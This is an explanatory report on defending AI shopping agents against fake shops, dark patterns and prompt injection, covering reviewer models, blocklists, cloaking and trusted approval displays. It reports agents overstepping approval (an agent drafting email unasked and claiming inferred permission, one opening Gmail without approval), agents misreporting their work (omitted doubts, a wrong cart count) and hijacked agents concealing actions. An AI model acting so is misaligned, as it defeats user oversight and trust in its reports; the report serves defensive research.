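A rule that stopped every transaction after the agent raised a specific concern could have prevented up to 220 of the 492 harmful actions, lowering the overall rate from 22% to 12%. The number of legitimate purchases it would also stop depends on how often agents raise similar concerns about honest shops. The other 272 harmful actions would still have gone through, because the agent had named no specific risk.

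### Tricks added to an honest shop

ScamWorld's sites are fraudulent throughout, but an agent can also lose money to a trick on a working shop. Shi, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, built WebDecept, a tool that inserts such tricks into a test shop while an agent is using it. They gave five agents 45 shopping tasks, each running from finding a product to checkout. The agents ran on GPT-5.1, GPT-4o, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-Plus.

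The seven tricks included a standard pop-up and a standard banner, plus a version of each that another model tailored to the user's goal. A redirection changed where the agent's next link led. A cart add-on put an unrequested item, such as a donation, in the cart, and a price drift raised the total 20% above the correct amount.

Each of the five agents ran once with a one-sentence warning that websites may not be trustworthy and once with detailed rules. The rules required the agent to check that the cart held only what the user had requested and that the total matched the itemized costs, and to stop if something was wrong. The table shows the share of attempts reaching the trick that ended in an unsafe action, as a range across the five agents.

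| Trick | One-sentence warning | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Pop-up | 0–100% | 0–41% |
| Tailored pop-up | 2–100% | 0–89% |
| Banner | 0% | 0% |
| Tailored banner | 0–47% | 0–7% |
| Redirection | 100% | 84–100% |
| Cart add-on | 100% | 11–27% |
| Price drift | 100% | 75–100% |

The rules worked well against cart add-ons, where the agent only had to compare a list of items with the request. They did little against price drift, even though one rule described the exact check needed. GPT-5.1, which almost never clicked a pop-up, accepted the inflated total every time under both prompts. It noticed more often when the researchers raised the total to 1.5 or 2 times the correct price. Switching from screenshots alone to screenshots with labels or an accessibility tree made no difference to its failures on price drift. The agent had the figures it needed but did not add them up correctly, or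 did not act on the result.

The rules also cut GPT-5.1's completion rate on tasks with a cart add-on from 53% to 9%. In a few of these tasks, it did better than its instructions by removing the extra item and finishing the purchase. Shi and colleagues see a risk even in that behavior, since an agent inclined to fix a problem and carry on may miss a hidden one.

### How far a warning in the prompt goes

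In ScamWorld, Wu and colleagues added one sentence to the user's request, telling three of the models that some websites may be scams and to check before paying or sharing details. Harmful actions on payment tasks fell from 34% to 2%, while completion of tasks on legitimate sites fell by only 3 points. Telling the models that their payments were real and irreversible had almost no net effect.

The warning helped even in the 155 failures where the agent had originally named no risk. When warned, the agent stopped and alerted the user in 146 of them. The evidence had been on the page, but the agent had not acted on it without the warning.

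Results elsewhere were weaker. Roy and colleagues tried a one-line privacy reminder, a phishing checklist and an instruction to pause and reflect before submitting anything. Average leakage of critical data fell from 72.7% without guidance to 49.4% with the instruction to pause, but Llama 4 Scout hardly improved. In the AgentBait tests, safety instructions in the agent's prompt were the weakest of the five defenses. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested agents on 700 tasks involving dark patterns, interface designs meant to steer users into choices they didn't intend. Giving the agent definitions and examples of dark patterns reduced the patterns' success by 12% on average.

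ScamWorld used newer models than the other three studies, and it always included a visible red flag. Either difference could explain why its warning worked so much better, and no experiment has yet tested them separately. Anyone building a shopping agent should include a warning, but the 2% figure probably overstates the protection against a shop whose page contains no red flag, because a warning makes the model read the page more carefully without giving it any other information.

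### Adding a second model as a reviewer

A common remedy is to have a second model check the first one's work. How much this adds depends on what the reviewer reads.

| Reviewer reads | Example | What it can catch | Why it may approve the fake camera shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page | AgentBait's Supervisor | Visible signs of fraud, planted instructions, unexpected demands for data | The false claims look like an honest shop's |
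| The agent's output | Brave's alignment checker | Actions that don't match the request, doubts the agent writes down | The output repeats the false claims or omits the doubts |
| The user's goal and facts about the action | Chrome's User Alignment Critic | Actions that depart from the goal | Buying a camera is what the user asked for |

#### Reading the same page

In DECEPTICON, a second model examined each page and told the agent which elements to avoid. This defense reduced the success of dark patterns by 28.6% on average, more than twice the effect of the prompt. It was least effective against misdirection, where it did worse than the prompt alone. One example of misdirection is a consent question that asks whether the user opposes not allowing the site to share personal data. An agent recognized that question as deceptive and worked out that opposing "not allowing" means allowing, but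 still chose "yes".

The second model in that experiment could only advise the agent, so it was not a separate layer of defense. The agent received the second model's findings along with the page and sometimes proceeded despite them.

Wu, Hong and colleagues let their reviewer, Supervisor, block actions. It compares the page with facts in the user's instructions and checks each action against the permissions that the task seems to require. Supervisor cut AgentBait's success rate by 78.1% on average, while the completion rate for harmless tasks fell only from 81.7% to 79.0%. Attacks succeeded between 16.6% and 18.2% of the time, depending on which of seven models ran Supervisor. These averages don't show whether the models missed the same attacks, but they suggest that a stronger model would have helped little.

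Supervisor also received information that a shopper may not provide. In one test, the instructions stated that the official job application required no sensitive information, so a pop-up asking for an ID number contradicted them. Few people who ask an agent to buy a camera will include similar facts about the shop.

ScamWorld provides the best evidence for using a reviewer that reads the same page. When asked directly whether a site was legitimate or a scam, the six models identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them during a task. They mislabeled at most 9% of the legitimate sites as scams. Even the same model can therefore detect a scam it missed the first time if it is asked whether the shop is honest rather than how to finish the purchase.

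The models would probably do worse on the open web. Every scam site in the test had a visible red flag, and certain fake trust signals appeared only on the scam sites. In a closer look at 80 sites, the models cited fake trust signals on nearly all of them but identified the actual fraud on only a third to a half. Much of their success may have come from the sites' generally dubious appearance, and a scammer who tests pages against the reviewer can remove whatever makes them look suspicious.

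#### Reading the agent's output

A reviewer that reads the page can also fall for planted instructions. Brave therefore keeps raw web content away from its "alignment checker," a second model that judges whether the agent's response matches the user's request. If it doesn't, the browser warns the user and asks for explicit permission.

This removes the direct route from the page to the reviewer, but Brave acknowledges that a malicious page can still manipulate the agent into producing output designed to attack the reviewer. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* require developers to assume that an attacker who controls any of a model's input can control all of its output, so they can't use a model to clean up untrusted data.

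The rule is about deliberate attacks on software, but ordinary false claims reach a reviewer the same way when the agent repeats them. A reviewer who reads the agent's summary is also less likely to notice a problem than one who reads the page, because the summary may omit the strange terms or the badly copied logo.

If the reviewer could also read the agent's private reasoning, it would see many of the doubts it otherwise misses, but it would also see the agent's excuses for ignoring them. Roy and colleagues describe agents that wrote out why a site looked suspicious, then reasoned that they had done their due diligence or that the form must be secure because it was described as secure. A reviewer could find such an argument as convincing as the agent did. It would probably do better if it saw the concern without the argument for ignoring it.

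#### Staying away from the web

Chrome's User Alignment Critic receives the least information of the three, only the user's goal and metadata about the proposed action. Parker explains that a veto sends feedback to the planning model, which tries another plan and can return control to the user after repeated failures. The critic has less context than the planner, but its task is simpler because it only approves or rejects actions.

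Chrome also limits which origins the agent can use. An origin is the unit browsers use to keep one website's data separate from another's. The design has two lists for each task, one of origins the agent may read and one of origins where it may also click and type. Before the planner can open a new site, a variant of the critic checks whether the site is relevant to the task. Content from irrelevant origins, such as an advertisement embedded in the page, never reaches the model. A separate fixed rule limits model-written addresses to known public ones, because a made-up address could carry private data to an attacker. Google's first version had only the list of sites where the agent could act.

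These restrictions are suited to stopping attacks that pull the agent away from its task. For example, an attacker might plant an instruction in a camera review for the agent to open the user's email and copy a password. The email site is irrelevant to buying a camera, so the origin check should block it. If that check fails, the critic should still veto the action.

Parker gives no catch rate for the critic. The nearest measured equivalent is AGrail, an existing defense that Wu, Hong and colleagues compared with Supervisor. AGrail infers permissions from the user's prompt and the planned action. It reduced AgentBait's success by 63.9%, a strong result for a check with so little context, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 81.7% to 72.4%. AGrail failed in the job application test because it prioritized filling in every field over withholding unnecessary data.

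AgentBait also found that attacks succeeded more often the closer they came to the user's goal. With no added defense, they succeeded about 54% of the time when the harmful step contradicted the goal, about 74% when it seemed to fit but asked for too much, and 81% when it matched the goal and only the page's story was false in a way that contradicted the user's instructions. Wu, Hong and colleagues' definitions exclude the remaining case, in which the step matches the goal and nothing in the instructions contradicts the page. The fake camera shop is such a case, so neither the 78.1% for Supervisor nor the 63.9% for AGrail applies to it.

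The critic could still catch some overcharging at that shop if the metadata includes the total. A 20% price drift would bring the $849 camera to about $1,019, above the user's $900 limit. A 5% drift would bring it to about $891, which is within the limit. If the shop charges the advertised price, the purchase matches the request and the critic has no grounds to reject it, as in the earlier example. The origin check can also miss the fake shop, because a camera shop is relevant to buying a camera whether or not it is real.

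## Reputation checks: what they know that the page does not tell them

A reputation check can supply information about the seller, which Chrome's critic lacked. It judges a site by its history, such as when the site was registered, whether anyone has reported it and what others have written about it. The check adds less when the scammer wrote more of that history.

### Who controls each signal

*LOKI* (Paudel and Stringhini, 2025) presents a scam detector that uses 103 features of a website, in five groups: the domain's popularity, its technical settings, the form of its address, its registration record and the content of the page. Only the last group comes from the page itself, but a scammer who owns the domain also chooses its technical settings and supplies the name in its registration record. The scammer can't choose the registration date, because the registry that runs the domain's ending,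 such as .shop or .com, records it.

| Signal | Who controls it | What a scammer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist entry | The list's operator | Avoid notice, or move to a new domain |
| Registration date | The registry | Wait, or take over an older domain |
| Registered owner's name | The owner | Lie, or hide behind a privacy service |
| Search results and review sites | Many people, including the scammer | Plant pages, profiles and reviews |
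| Security certificate (the padlock) | An issuer that checks only who controls the domain | Get one for free |
| Trust badges, reviews on the page, company details | The shop's operator | Write anything |

The padlock is easy to overrate because an outside body issues the certificate behind it. *ReDence* (Kaur, Horáček and colleagues, 2026) describes a fake giveaway that used the branding of the retailer DICK'S Sporting Goods and asked for card details to claim a free backpack. The site's certificate was valid, but it showed only that the connection led to that domain, not who was behind it.

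Search results and review sites contain real outside evidence mixed with planted material. Of 1,663 known scam sites that Paudel and Stringhini looked up, 592 had a profile or reviews on Trustpilot, a consumer review site. Some of those reviews may be warnings from victims, so an agent has to read them rather than treat a profile as a good sign. In one year, Google blocked or removed more than 12 million fake business profiles on Google Maps. A high search ranking is also weak evidence that a site is legitimate. Among the scam sites that LOKI's searches found, 14% appeared in Google's top 20 results, 22% in Bing's and 45% in Baidu's.

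### How a site gets onto a blocklist

A blocklist contains addresses that somebody has already judged harmful. The best known is Google Safe Browsing, which Chrome, Safari and Firefox all use. Several steps have to happen before the list protects anyone from a harmful site.

Before Google can list a harmful site, it must learn of the address from its crawlers, from people's reports, or from Chrome. According to Google's *How Chrome Safe Browsing keeps your browsing data private*, the browser may send the address and bits of the page when it detects suspicious behavior, for instance when a user enters a saved password on an uncommon site or a page fails a phishing check. Google then has to confirm that the site is harmful and add it to the list.

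Finally, the entry must reach browsers. Chrome used to check each address against a copy of the list on the user's device and refresh that copy every 30 to 60 minutes. By the time Google (2024) announced a replacement, most unsafe sites existed for less than 10 minutes, so many appeared and disappeared between updates. Chrome now sends an encrypted part of the address's digital fingerprint to a server that holds the current list. This nearly eliminates the delay in this step but leaves the earlier ones. In the standard mode, the check still covers only sites that Google has already confirmed as unsafe.

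A reputation service may take a long time to notice a fake shop. An agent that pays with a saved card doesn't reuse a password, so it never triggers a check based on password reuse. A customer has little reason to complain until the parcel is late, and by then the shop may have been taking orders for weeks.

### Delay and coverage

The average delay of 4.5 days mentioned earlier comes from *7 Days Later*, by Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025). They revisited 286,237 phishing addresses every 30 minutes, using a feed run by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. The median delay was 5.8 hours, since some very slow cases pull the average up, but the median site went offline within 5.5 hours. Safe Browsing listed 18.4% of the addresses, and 84% of those listings came after the site was down. The list therefore covered only about 3% of the addresses while they were live.

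Lee and colleagues used the downloadable version of the list, which leaves out the checks added by Chrome's optional Enhanced mode. Kaur and colleagues included those checks and also covered fake shops. In October 2026, they ran their detector on newly certified domains and confirmed 4,042 scam sites by hand. They opened each site immediately in Chrome with Enhanced mode on, in Microsoft Edge with its SmartScreen protection, and with two popular browser extensions, then kept checking for a week. The table compares 793 online-purchase scams, the category closest to the fake camera shop, with 374 sites impersonating banks or card companies.

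| Tool | Purchase scams flagged at discovery | Within 7 days | Median delay | Bank impersonation flagged at discovery | Within 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Safe Browsing | 12.5% | 26.7% | 96 hours | 44.1% | 69.8% |
| Microsoft SmartScreen | 11.2% | 24.8% | 109 hours | 42.0% | 70.6% |
| Malwarebytes Browser Guard | 12.4% | 33.1% | 71 hours | 36.1% | 71.7% |
| Norton Safe Web | 14.8% | 40.2% | 81 hours | 52.1% | 81.0% |

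The one-week figures are probably better than usual, because Kaur and colleagues reported every site to all four companies as soon as they identified it. Even so, Safe Browsing had flagged only about a quarter of the purchase scams by then. Lack of time doesn't explain this, since fake shops stay online longer than most phishing pages. After a week, 31% of the purchase scams had gone offline, compared with about 80% of the sites impersonating banks.

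Detection seems to depend more on what a site asks for. Across all 17 kinds of scam in the study, Safe Browsing initially flagged 44% of the sites that tried to steal login credentials and 8% of the rest. Scam detection developed around credential phishing, and a shop that asks only for payment doesn't resemble a phishing site.

Checking several lists helps less than their separate coverage suggests. At discovery, each of the four tools flagged between 15% and 20% of the 4,042 sites. If they had missed sites independently, together they would have flagged about 52%, but they flagged 27.5%. Without the credential phishing sites, they flagged 17%, where independence predicts about 31%. The tools might overlap because the companies copy from one another, or because the same sites are hard for all of them to detect. The second explanation is more likely, because Lee and colleagues cite earlier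 research that found blocklists don't share their entries. Lists can also differ greatly in when they add a site. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found that one public list added phishing domains a median of 64 days after the Anti-Phishing Working Group had detected them.

### Failing together with the model

A lookup has no information about a site that nobody has examined, so companies have added classifiers that evaluate the page itself. Google's *Defending 1 billion Chrome users with Enhanced Protection* describes how Chrome's Enhanced mode compares a site's address and contents with those of safe sites. Chrome's on-device scam scanner also classifies pages, and has used a small language model, Gemini Nano, since 2025.

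*Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025) describes how the process worked at launch. When a page showed a feature typical of these scams, such as an attempt to take over the keyboard, Chrome gave the page's content to the model. The model extracted signals such as the page's apparent purpose. For users of Enhanced mode, Chrome sent these signals to Safe Browsing, which combined them with other information about the site and decided whether to show a warning. Newly discovered scam sites also went onto the blocklists that protect everyone else.

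A blocklist entry may therefore come from a model's reading of the page. This helps against an obvious scam, but a shop that looks honest to the agent's planning model may also look honest to the classifier. The shop may not reach the classifier at all, because it has no need to take over a visitor's keyboard. Planted instructions can also target the classifier, and Bawa and colleagues list prompt injection among the potential exploits they are working on.

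Detectors built by researchers also rely heavily on the page. Paudel and Stringhini cite an earlier detector of fraudulent shops that drew 10 of its 15 most influential features from page content. Such detectors can work well. BeyondPhish, which combines page features with registration data and linked social media accounts, caught 82% of the online-purchase scams in Kaur and colleagues' test set. But like the model reviewers in the previous section, these detectors are vulnerable to a scammer who revises the page until it passes.

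Two checks can also fail together when they use different data. A week-old scam shop with a polished page can pass both the blocklist and the model, because no one has complained about the shop yet and nothing on the page looks suspicious. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect in software, where independently written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

The measurements suggest that blocklists and agents are weak against some of the same scams. Safe Browsing covers credential phishing much better than other scams, and ScamWorld's agents were far more careful with credentials than with payments. The two studies used different sites, so they can't show whether the individual shops that fool an agent are also more likely to be missing from the blocklist.

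For fake shops, it makes only a small difference whether the list flags the same shops that the agent would refuse. ScamWorld found a 31% payment rate for non-delivery fraud. A list that flagged 12.5% of fake shops, independently of the agent's refusals, would lower that rate to about 27%. If the list flagged only shops that the agent would have refused anyway, the rate would stay at 31%.

### Cloaking

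Cloaking means serving different versions of a page to different visitors, such as a harmless one to security scanners and the scam to everyone else. The layers' different views of a page are normally an advantage, but cloaking makes them a weakness because the attacker chooses what each layer sees. A scanner that receives the harmless version will correctly rate it as harmless, and that rating then makes the scam look safe.

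*PhishLumos* (2025) gives an idea of how well cloaked phishing sites evade scanners. The system started from known cloaked sites, traced the campaigns behind them and found 77,391 further addresses. Its developers submitted these to VirusTotal, which combines the results of 90 security engines, and nearly 20% drew no warning from any engine. A few of the addresses may have been harmless, but the test also favored the engines by counting a single warning as a detection.

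Redirection can similarly hide a scam behind a harmless-looking address. Lee and colleagues found that Safe Browsing was about eight times less likely to detect phishing addresses that redirected visitors.

A scanner on the user's device is harder to fool with cloaking because it reads the page that the browser received, whereas a remote crawler may receive a different one. Bawa and colleagues give this as one reason for running the model on the device. But reading the same page as the agent also exposes the scanner to the same false claims.

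Websites can now also single out browsing agents. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) trained a classifier on the network traffic and behavior of six agent frameworks that separated agents, ordinary crawlers and people with 100% accuracy. Wang (2026), in *FP-Agent*, distinguished seven browsing agents from people and from one another by how they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. Bot detection from Cloudflare, a large internet security company, recognized only one of the seven. Website owners can use such methods legitimately, for example to control unwanted scraping, but a scammer could use them to decide who sees the scam.

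Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, demonstrated a site that showed people a harmless page and AI agents a malicious one. The attack worked against a coding agent running each of three leading models of the time. The test was small and used one internal website, and Zychlinski leaves measuring how often this happens on the live web to future work.

If a fake shop used this technique, a reputation scanner and a user who opened the address on a phone might both find nothing wrong. Their agreement would look like confirmation, as it did with the two frozen sensors on flight 888T.

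### Scams on reputable domains

A scammer can also borrow somebody else's reputation, either by putting the page on a platform that hosts many honest sites or by breaking into an established site. The domain's age and popularity then count in the scam's favor. A blocklist operator can't list the whole domain without blocking the honest pages too.

This is common in phishing. About 45% of the 90,356 phishing domains that Lee and colleagues classified were on web-hosting services such as Wix, as were 69% of those imitating Facebook and its parent company, Meta. The choice of host can affect detection. *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) studied PDF files that lure readers into clicking harmful links. On average, five security engines flagged files on ordinary website hosting, while only one flagged files in cloud storage.

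For a shop on a shared platform, a registration lookup gives the age of the platform's domain. The date the seller opened an account would be much more informative, but the lookup doesn't provide it.

Hacked sites cause a similar problem. Paudel and Stringhini note that attackers have compromised high-ranking websites and redirected their visitors to illicit ones. A check on the address in the search results would then approve a site that only redirects the user. The check has to cover every address along the way, including the one that receives the payment. In the fake ALDI case, the landing page and the shop were on different domains.

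A reputation check can catch a redirection that the agent's model misses. The redirections in Shi and colleagues' tests didn't show in screenshots but did appear in the accessibility tree. GPT-5.1 had access to both and still consistently failed to detect them. Ordinary code can compare the new domain with the expected one every time, however convincing the page is.

### Evidence about the fake camera shop

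The camera shop's badges, rating and returns policy all came from its operator, so they add no independent evidence about the seller, and neither does a padlock.

The blocklist is independent of the page, but a shop's absence from it is only weak evidence that the shop is honest. Suppose the list contains one in eight fake shops and no honest ones. A clean result then multiplies the odds of fraud by 0.875, which lowers a 10% chance that the shop is fake to about 8.9%. An agent that reports "no security warnings" to the user gives this result far more weight than it deserves.

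The registration date is more useful. A page can claim years in business, but if the operator registered the domain last week, they can't change that record. However, every honest shop is new at some point. An early version of Kaur and colleagues' system wrongly flagged 34 of 1,200 legitimate sites, and it tended to give too much weight to features such as a recent domain, few reviews and a sparse website. A new domain is therefore a better reason to investigate a shop than to block it.

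Investigating the shop would mean looking beyond its site. Two experienced analysts who worked with Kaur and colleagues mainly checked companies, contact details and reviews through outside services such as Google Maps, LinkedIn and the Better Business Bureau, a US organization that collects complaints. They found automated scam checkers less helpful because these often returned benign or inconclusive results. Searching for the shop's phone number or distinctive phrases can also reveal that other scam sites have used them, even when the shop's domain is new.

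ReDence automates this kind of work by searching the web and clicking through the site. It caught 98% of the scams in its test set and wrongly flagged about 3% of the legitimate sites. It took a median of 44 seconds per site, which is a short delay before an $849 purchase. The test didn't measure how much of this success came from outside evidence.

Searches are less useful when a shop is only a week old. There may be no complaints yet, the operator may have planted the first reviews, and several pages repeating one review are still only one source. A company number on the page could belong to a real business that has nothing to do with the shop, so finding it in a government register would prove only that the business exists.

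The manufacturer's list of authorized dealers doesn't depend on reports from earlier victims, and the shop's operator can't add a name to it. The agent would have to check the shop's domain against the list, because a fake shop can copy a real dealer's name. An unlisted shop could still be an honest independent seller, but its absence from the list would give the agent a specific reason, from outside the page, to question the purchase.

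## Human approval: what the person is shown

If a shop is not on the manufacturer's list of dealers, an agent has a good reason to consult the user before it pays. Agents usually do this through an approval step, where the agent pauses until a person decides whether an action goes ahead. The person may have information that no other layer has, such as which camera shops their friends have used. Whether that information helps depends on what the approval request shows them.

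### When agents ask

The harness holds the proposed action until the user answers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out, in a study of software practitioners, that agents try to find another way to finish the task. If the user refuses, they may therefore get a different request for much the same thing.

Commercial agents differ in how often they ask for approval. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Four of them, which worked as chatbots or on the user's own computer, often asked for approval. The fifth, ChatGPT's agent mode, was the closest to a shopping agent because it controlled a remote browser. The researchers found no way to approve or deny its actions in that browser. It freely opened Gmail there, although this needed permission elsewhere in ChatGPT.

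Even when set to "Needs approval," the Claude chatbot once created an email draft without asking, then said it had inferred permission from the user's prompt. The products have changed since then, but anyone who relies on human approval as a layer of defense should first check that the agent asks for it.

### The page, the agent's description and a trusted display

When an agent asks for approval, the person may be able to look at the page, for example in the tab where the agent is working. The page has more detail than a summary, but it also has everything the scammer wrote to persuade a buyer. Reading it also takes some of the time the agent was meant to save.

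A narrated approval is an approval request that the agent writes, such as the one at the fake camera shop that mentioned good reviews and free returns. It is quick to read, but the agent chooses which facts to include and may take most of them from the page.

A trusted display is an approval request built directly from the action that will run. Neither the agent nor the page can alter the code that builds it. That code reads the payee and the amount from the pending order and shows them where the agent and the page can't write, such as in the browser's own window frame or on a phone. For the camera, it would show the amount, $849, and the shop's web address as the payee. It would leave out the rating and the returns policy, which aren't part of the payment.

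Interfaces often combine these. Operator, an earlier browsing agent from OpenAI, showed its written plan next to a view of the page, so a person with the time and patience could compare them.

### How an honest agent passes on its mistakes

A narrated approval can mislead even when the agent reports everything accurately as far as it can tell. An agent that believes the fake camera shop's page would write the same request for an honest shop with the same offer, so a person who reads only the request can't tell the two shops apart, however careful they are. A model that reads only the page has the same problem. The request may also leave out the agent's doubts, as the messages in ScamWorld usually did.

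An agent can also be wrong about its own actions, even when no one has planted anything on the page. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that logs its steps beside a live view of the browser. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The agent logged that three items had gone into the cart, and the participant believed it, although the cart in the live view held only two.

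That was the only failure in nine completed attempts at the task, which was the easiest of the three. The participants and the agent together got a wrong result in 5 of 10 attempts at collecting recipes and 10 of 12 attempts at calculating the savings from an aquarium pass.

The researchers then designed an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a final study, 12 people found errors faster with the new interface, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer than people who missed one with the old interface. Across the studies, participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. The samples were small and none of the web pages were deceptive, but the results suggest that having the agent explain itself more clearly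 may not fix narrated approvals, because a clear account of a sensible search for cameras would make the fake shop look like a sensible choice.

### Overseeing an agent on manipulative pages

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested what people notice on deceptive pages. They built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern, such as a pre-ticked consent box or a confusingly worded question. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and oversaw the browsing agent Operator on the other eight. The researchers didn't tell them that the study was about dark patterns.

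Participants in the oversight condition watched recordings of Operator at work. They could pause a recording, approve by letting it continue, or disagree by skipping it. Using recordings kept Operator's behavior the same for everyone but was less like real supervision, because nobody could take over the browser.

Averaged over the 16 patterns, people avoided the manipulation more often when overseeing Operator (85% of the time) than when working alone (72%). The paper's text describes an improvement in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its results table shows 10 improvements, 4 ties at 100% and 2 declines.

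Operator accounts for part of the gain. In an earlier phase without supervision, it avoided 11 of the patterns by itself and stopped to ask for confirmation at the other five. Those five are the best test of human approval as a defense, because the outcome depended on the person's answer.

| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected settings | 33% | 80% |
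| Trick question | 46% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Important information disguised as irrelevant | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only appears to be required | 40% | 25% |

The average for these five rose from 33% to 54%. Each figure comes from only about 11 people, so the differences between patterns are uncertain. Still, when the agent handed over the decision, the person let the manipulation through nearly half the time.

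People did better with an agent partly because they were cautious about the agent itself. They often stopped a task when Operator did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This protected them from manipulations they hadn't identified. Such caution would help less at a fake shop where the agent does everything the user expects.

Oversight also narrowed their attention. In 66% of responses about overseen tasks, participants reported noticing no manipulation, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product Operator had chosen or the tab it had opened. Thirteen said they had to guess why it made a choice, and one assumed it had picked the cheapest product. Tang and colleagues use "blind approval" for a confirmation given without such information.

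Showing people the page is therefore only a partial remedy. The participants who worked alone could see the whole page and still missed most of the manipulations in the table. In *SusBench* (2025), which planted dark patterns on websites that people were browsing without an agent, only four participants (13.8%) suspected that the researchers had planted them. Others took the pop-ups and protection plans for normal advertising. Manipulation that resembles ordinary commerce doesn't prompt much suspicion, so a convincing fake shop probably won't either.

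### Several signers and one altered display

Asking more people to approve an action doesn't help if they all rely on the same false information. On February 21, 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in ether from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

Bybit had kept the money in a wallet that required several people to sign each transfer. The signers reviewed transfers in a web interface from another company, Safe. According to Safe's statement on the forensic review, attackers had compromised the computer of a Safe developer and used it to disguise a malicious transaction. The signers saw what looked like a routine transfer between two of Bybit's own wallets, but the transaction they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet that held the money.

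Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. The signers' approvals were genuine and the cryptography worked as designed, but all the signers had read the same altered page. This was a common-mode failure, as with frozen sensors, so an extra signer using the same page would probably have approved too.

A trusted display has to be readable as well as accurate. The signers used separate hardware devices that received the real transaction, but the devices displayed it as technical data that was hard to interpret, so the signers did not notice that it differed from the web page. On flight 888T, the fuel record similarly contradicted the frozen sensors without alerting the crew.

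### The payee-and-amount rule in European payments

European payment regulators had already addressed part of this problem. A bank may ask a customer to authenticate an online payment, for example with a one-time code. If that code worked for any payment, a thief who obtained it could use it for a different one.

European technical standards from 2018 prevent this through a rule known as dynamic linking, which ties the code for a remote payment to a particular payee and amount. The payer must see both while authenticating, and a change to either makes the code invalid. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) uses the rule as a model for approvals of AI agents' actions.

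The rule requires showing the payee and amount, which lets the person notice if either is wrong. It also invalidates the approval if either changes, which prevents a page or a hijacked agent from getting approval for one payment and then making another. An approval that covers a whole session, or a tool such as "payments," lacks this second protection even if the person read the original request carefully.

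An approval display that shows only the payee and the amount can omit details that matter. Kodathala and colleagues compared a display limited to those two facts with one that listed the complete action. Against a simulated approver with assumed rates of overlooking details, attacks succeeded 20% of the time with the limited display and 6% with the complete one. Many of the test actions were emails, where the harm could be in the text or an additional recipient. Purchases also have such details, including the delivery address and whether the charge recurs monthly.

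### Testing a trusted display

Kodathala and colleagues built a system called Agent Step-Up to test these ideas. To take a consequential action, the agent sends it to a gateway, a program on a separate computer that the agent can't control. The gateway converts the action into a standard record of what will happen, including every recipient and amount, and shows that record on the user's phone. If the user approves, the phone signs a digital fingerprint of the record, and the gateway executes the stored action. If the agent sends a changed version after the approval, the gateway rejects it.

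The agent's own explanation can also appear on the phone, in a collapsed box labeled as untrusted. Everything else comes from the record.

In one example, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, but the agent has been hijacked and adds a hidden copy to another address. Its description of the email omits the copy but is otherwise accurate. The researchers gave this case to 15 language models acting as approvers, a role some products already give them in place of a person. All 15 approved the email when they read only the agent's description and refused it when they saw the trusted display.

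A larger test used 609 pairs of a user task and an injected attack from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. The agent claimed to be doing what the user had asked while it requested the attacker's action. The attacks succeeded 54% of the time with narrated approval and 3% of the time with the trusted display, where all the successful attacks used actions that the system's policy allowed without human approval.

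The approver in this test was a program that compared the complete display with the action the task called for. Kodathala and colleagues describe it as an upper bound because it is better at the job than any person. They also tried a simulated approver that trusted the agent's explanation whenever it was on the screen. With this approver, the trusted display gave no benefit, and 54% of attacks succeeded with either kind of approval. Removing the explanation from the display lowered the success rate to 5%. This is a strong argument for leaving the agent's explanation off the approval screen, or at least for finding out how much weight real users give it.

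The 15 language models judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that resembled attacks. They refused 30% of the attacks when given only the agent's description and 98% with the trusted display. With the description alone, they did well in one group of cases, where a web address imitated a familiar one, because the agent had repeated the suspicious address. They caught none of the attacks in which the description left out the harmful part.

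The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when they used the trusted display, compared with none when they used the descriptions. Most of these refusals were an artifact of the test. The researchers had replaced the contents of messages with placeholder text, which appeared only on the display, and 88 of the 103 refusals cited it. Without those, the models would have refused about 2%. The models made nearly the same decisions whether or not the display included the agent's text, unlike the simulated approver that trusted explanations.

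Using a separate phone made no measurable difference compared with a trusted display on the agent's own computer. But the experiments never compromised that computer's screen, so they couldn't show the main benefit of a second device. A second device might help in a case like the Bybit theft, if its screen is easy to understand. The study had no human participants, so it did not measure how many people would read either display.

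### The Verifiable Action Card

A trusted display for a browser has to work out what pressing a button will do, because the page chooses the button's label. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a button labeled "Save draft" that transfers money to a stranger. A confirmation based on the label would ask the user whether to save a draft.

Their design has five components. The system marks all text from the page as untrusted, to keep it separate from the user's instruction. Before an action that may be irreversible, ordinary code inspects the form behind the button and records the real destination, recipient and amount. A risk check compares this record with the instruction and flags any outside recipient or amount the user didn't name, and any submission during a task that only asked for information.

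The fourth component is the card, which appears in the browser's own interface with refusal as the default. Finally, just before sending the form, the browser compares the recipient and amount with those on the approved card. If either has changed, it stops and requests approval again. This check works like the European rule that changing a payment invalidates its authentication code.

Irshad and colleagues tested the card on 24 scenarios (13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks). They ran 293 trials in total, with agents on five models, and determined each outcome from what the server received rather than what the agent reported.

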